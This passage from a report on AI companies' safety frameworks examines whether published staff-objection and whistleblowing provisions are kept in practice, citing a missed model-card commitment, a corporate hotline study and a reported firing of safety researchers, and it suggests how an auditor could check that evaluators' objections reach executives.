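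Removing a staff objection provision can also affect employees directly, even if the company's practice stays the same. A worker who could once have cited the framework to her manager now has to rely on internal policy or the law.

### Why a published provision is not proof

In the first row of the table, 5 of the 35 published claims are empty. Real companies sometimes fail to keep commitments they have published. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

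The best direct test of promises about reporting comes from ordinary corporate hotlines. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes sent nearly 250 companies four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. At one company in five he met an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or directions to the wrong website. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through, and he concluded that claims of companies routinely ignoring allegations were overstated.

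An AI company could pass that test and still fail the evaluator, since a prompt reply shows only that someone is reading the reports.

Employees may also doubt that a written policy will protect them. OpenAI had already published its whistleblowing policy when it fired three safety researchers in October 2026, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for putting safety before its corporate interests.

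A count of objections would not show whether a procedure works. Harrison found wide agreement at the NRC that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

An auditor could learn more by choosing a few past releases and privately asking the evaluators who worked on them whether they had disagreed. If any had, the auditor could check whether the objection was in the file, whether the executive saw it before launch, and what answer the evaluator got.
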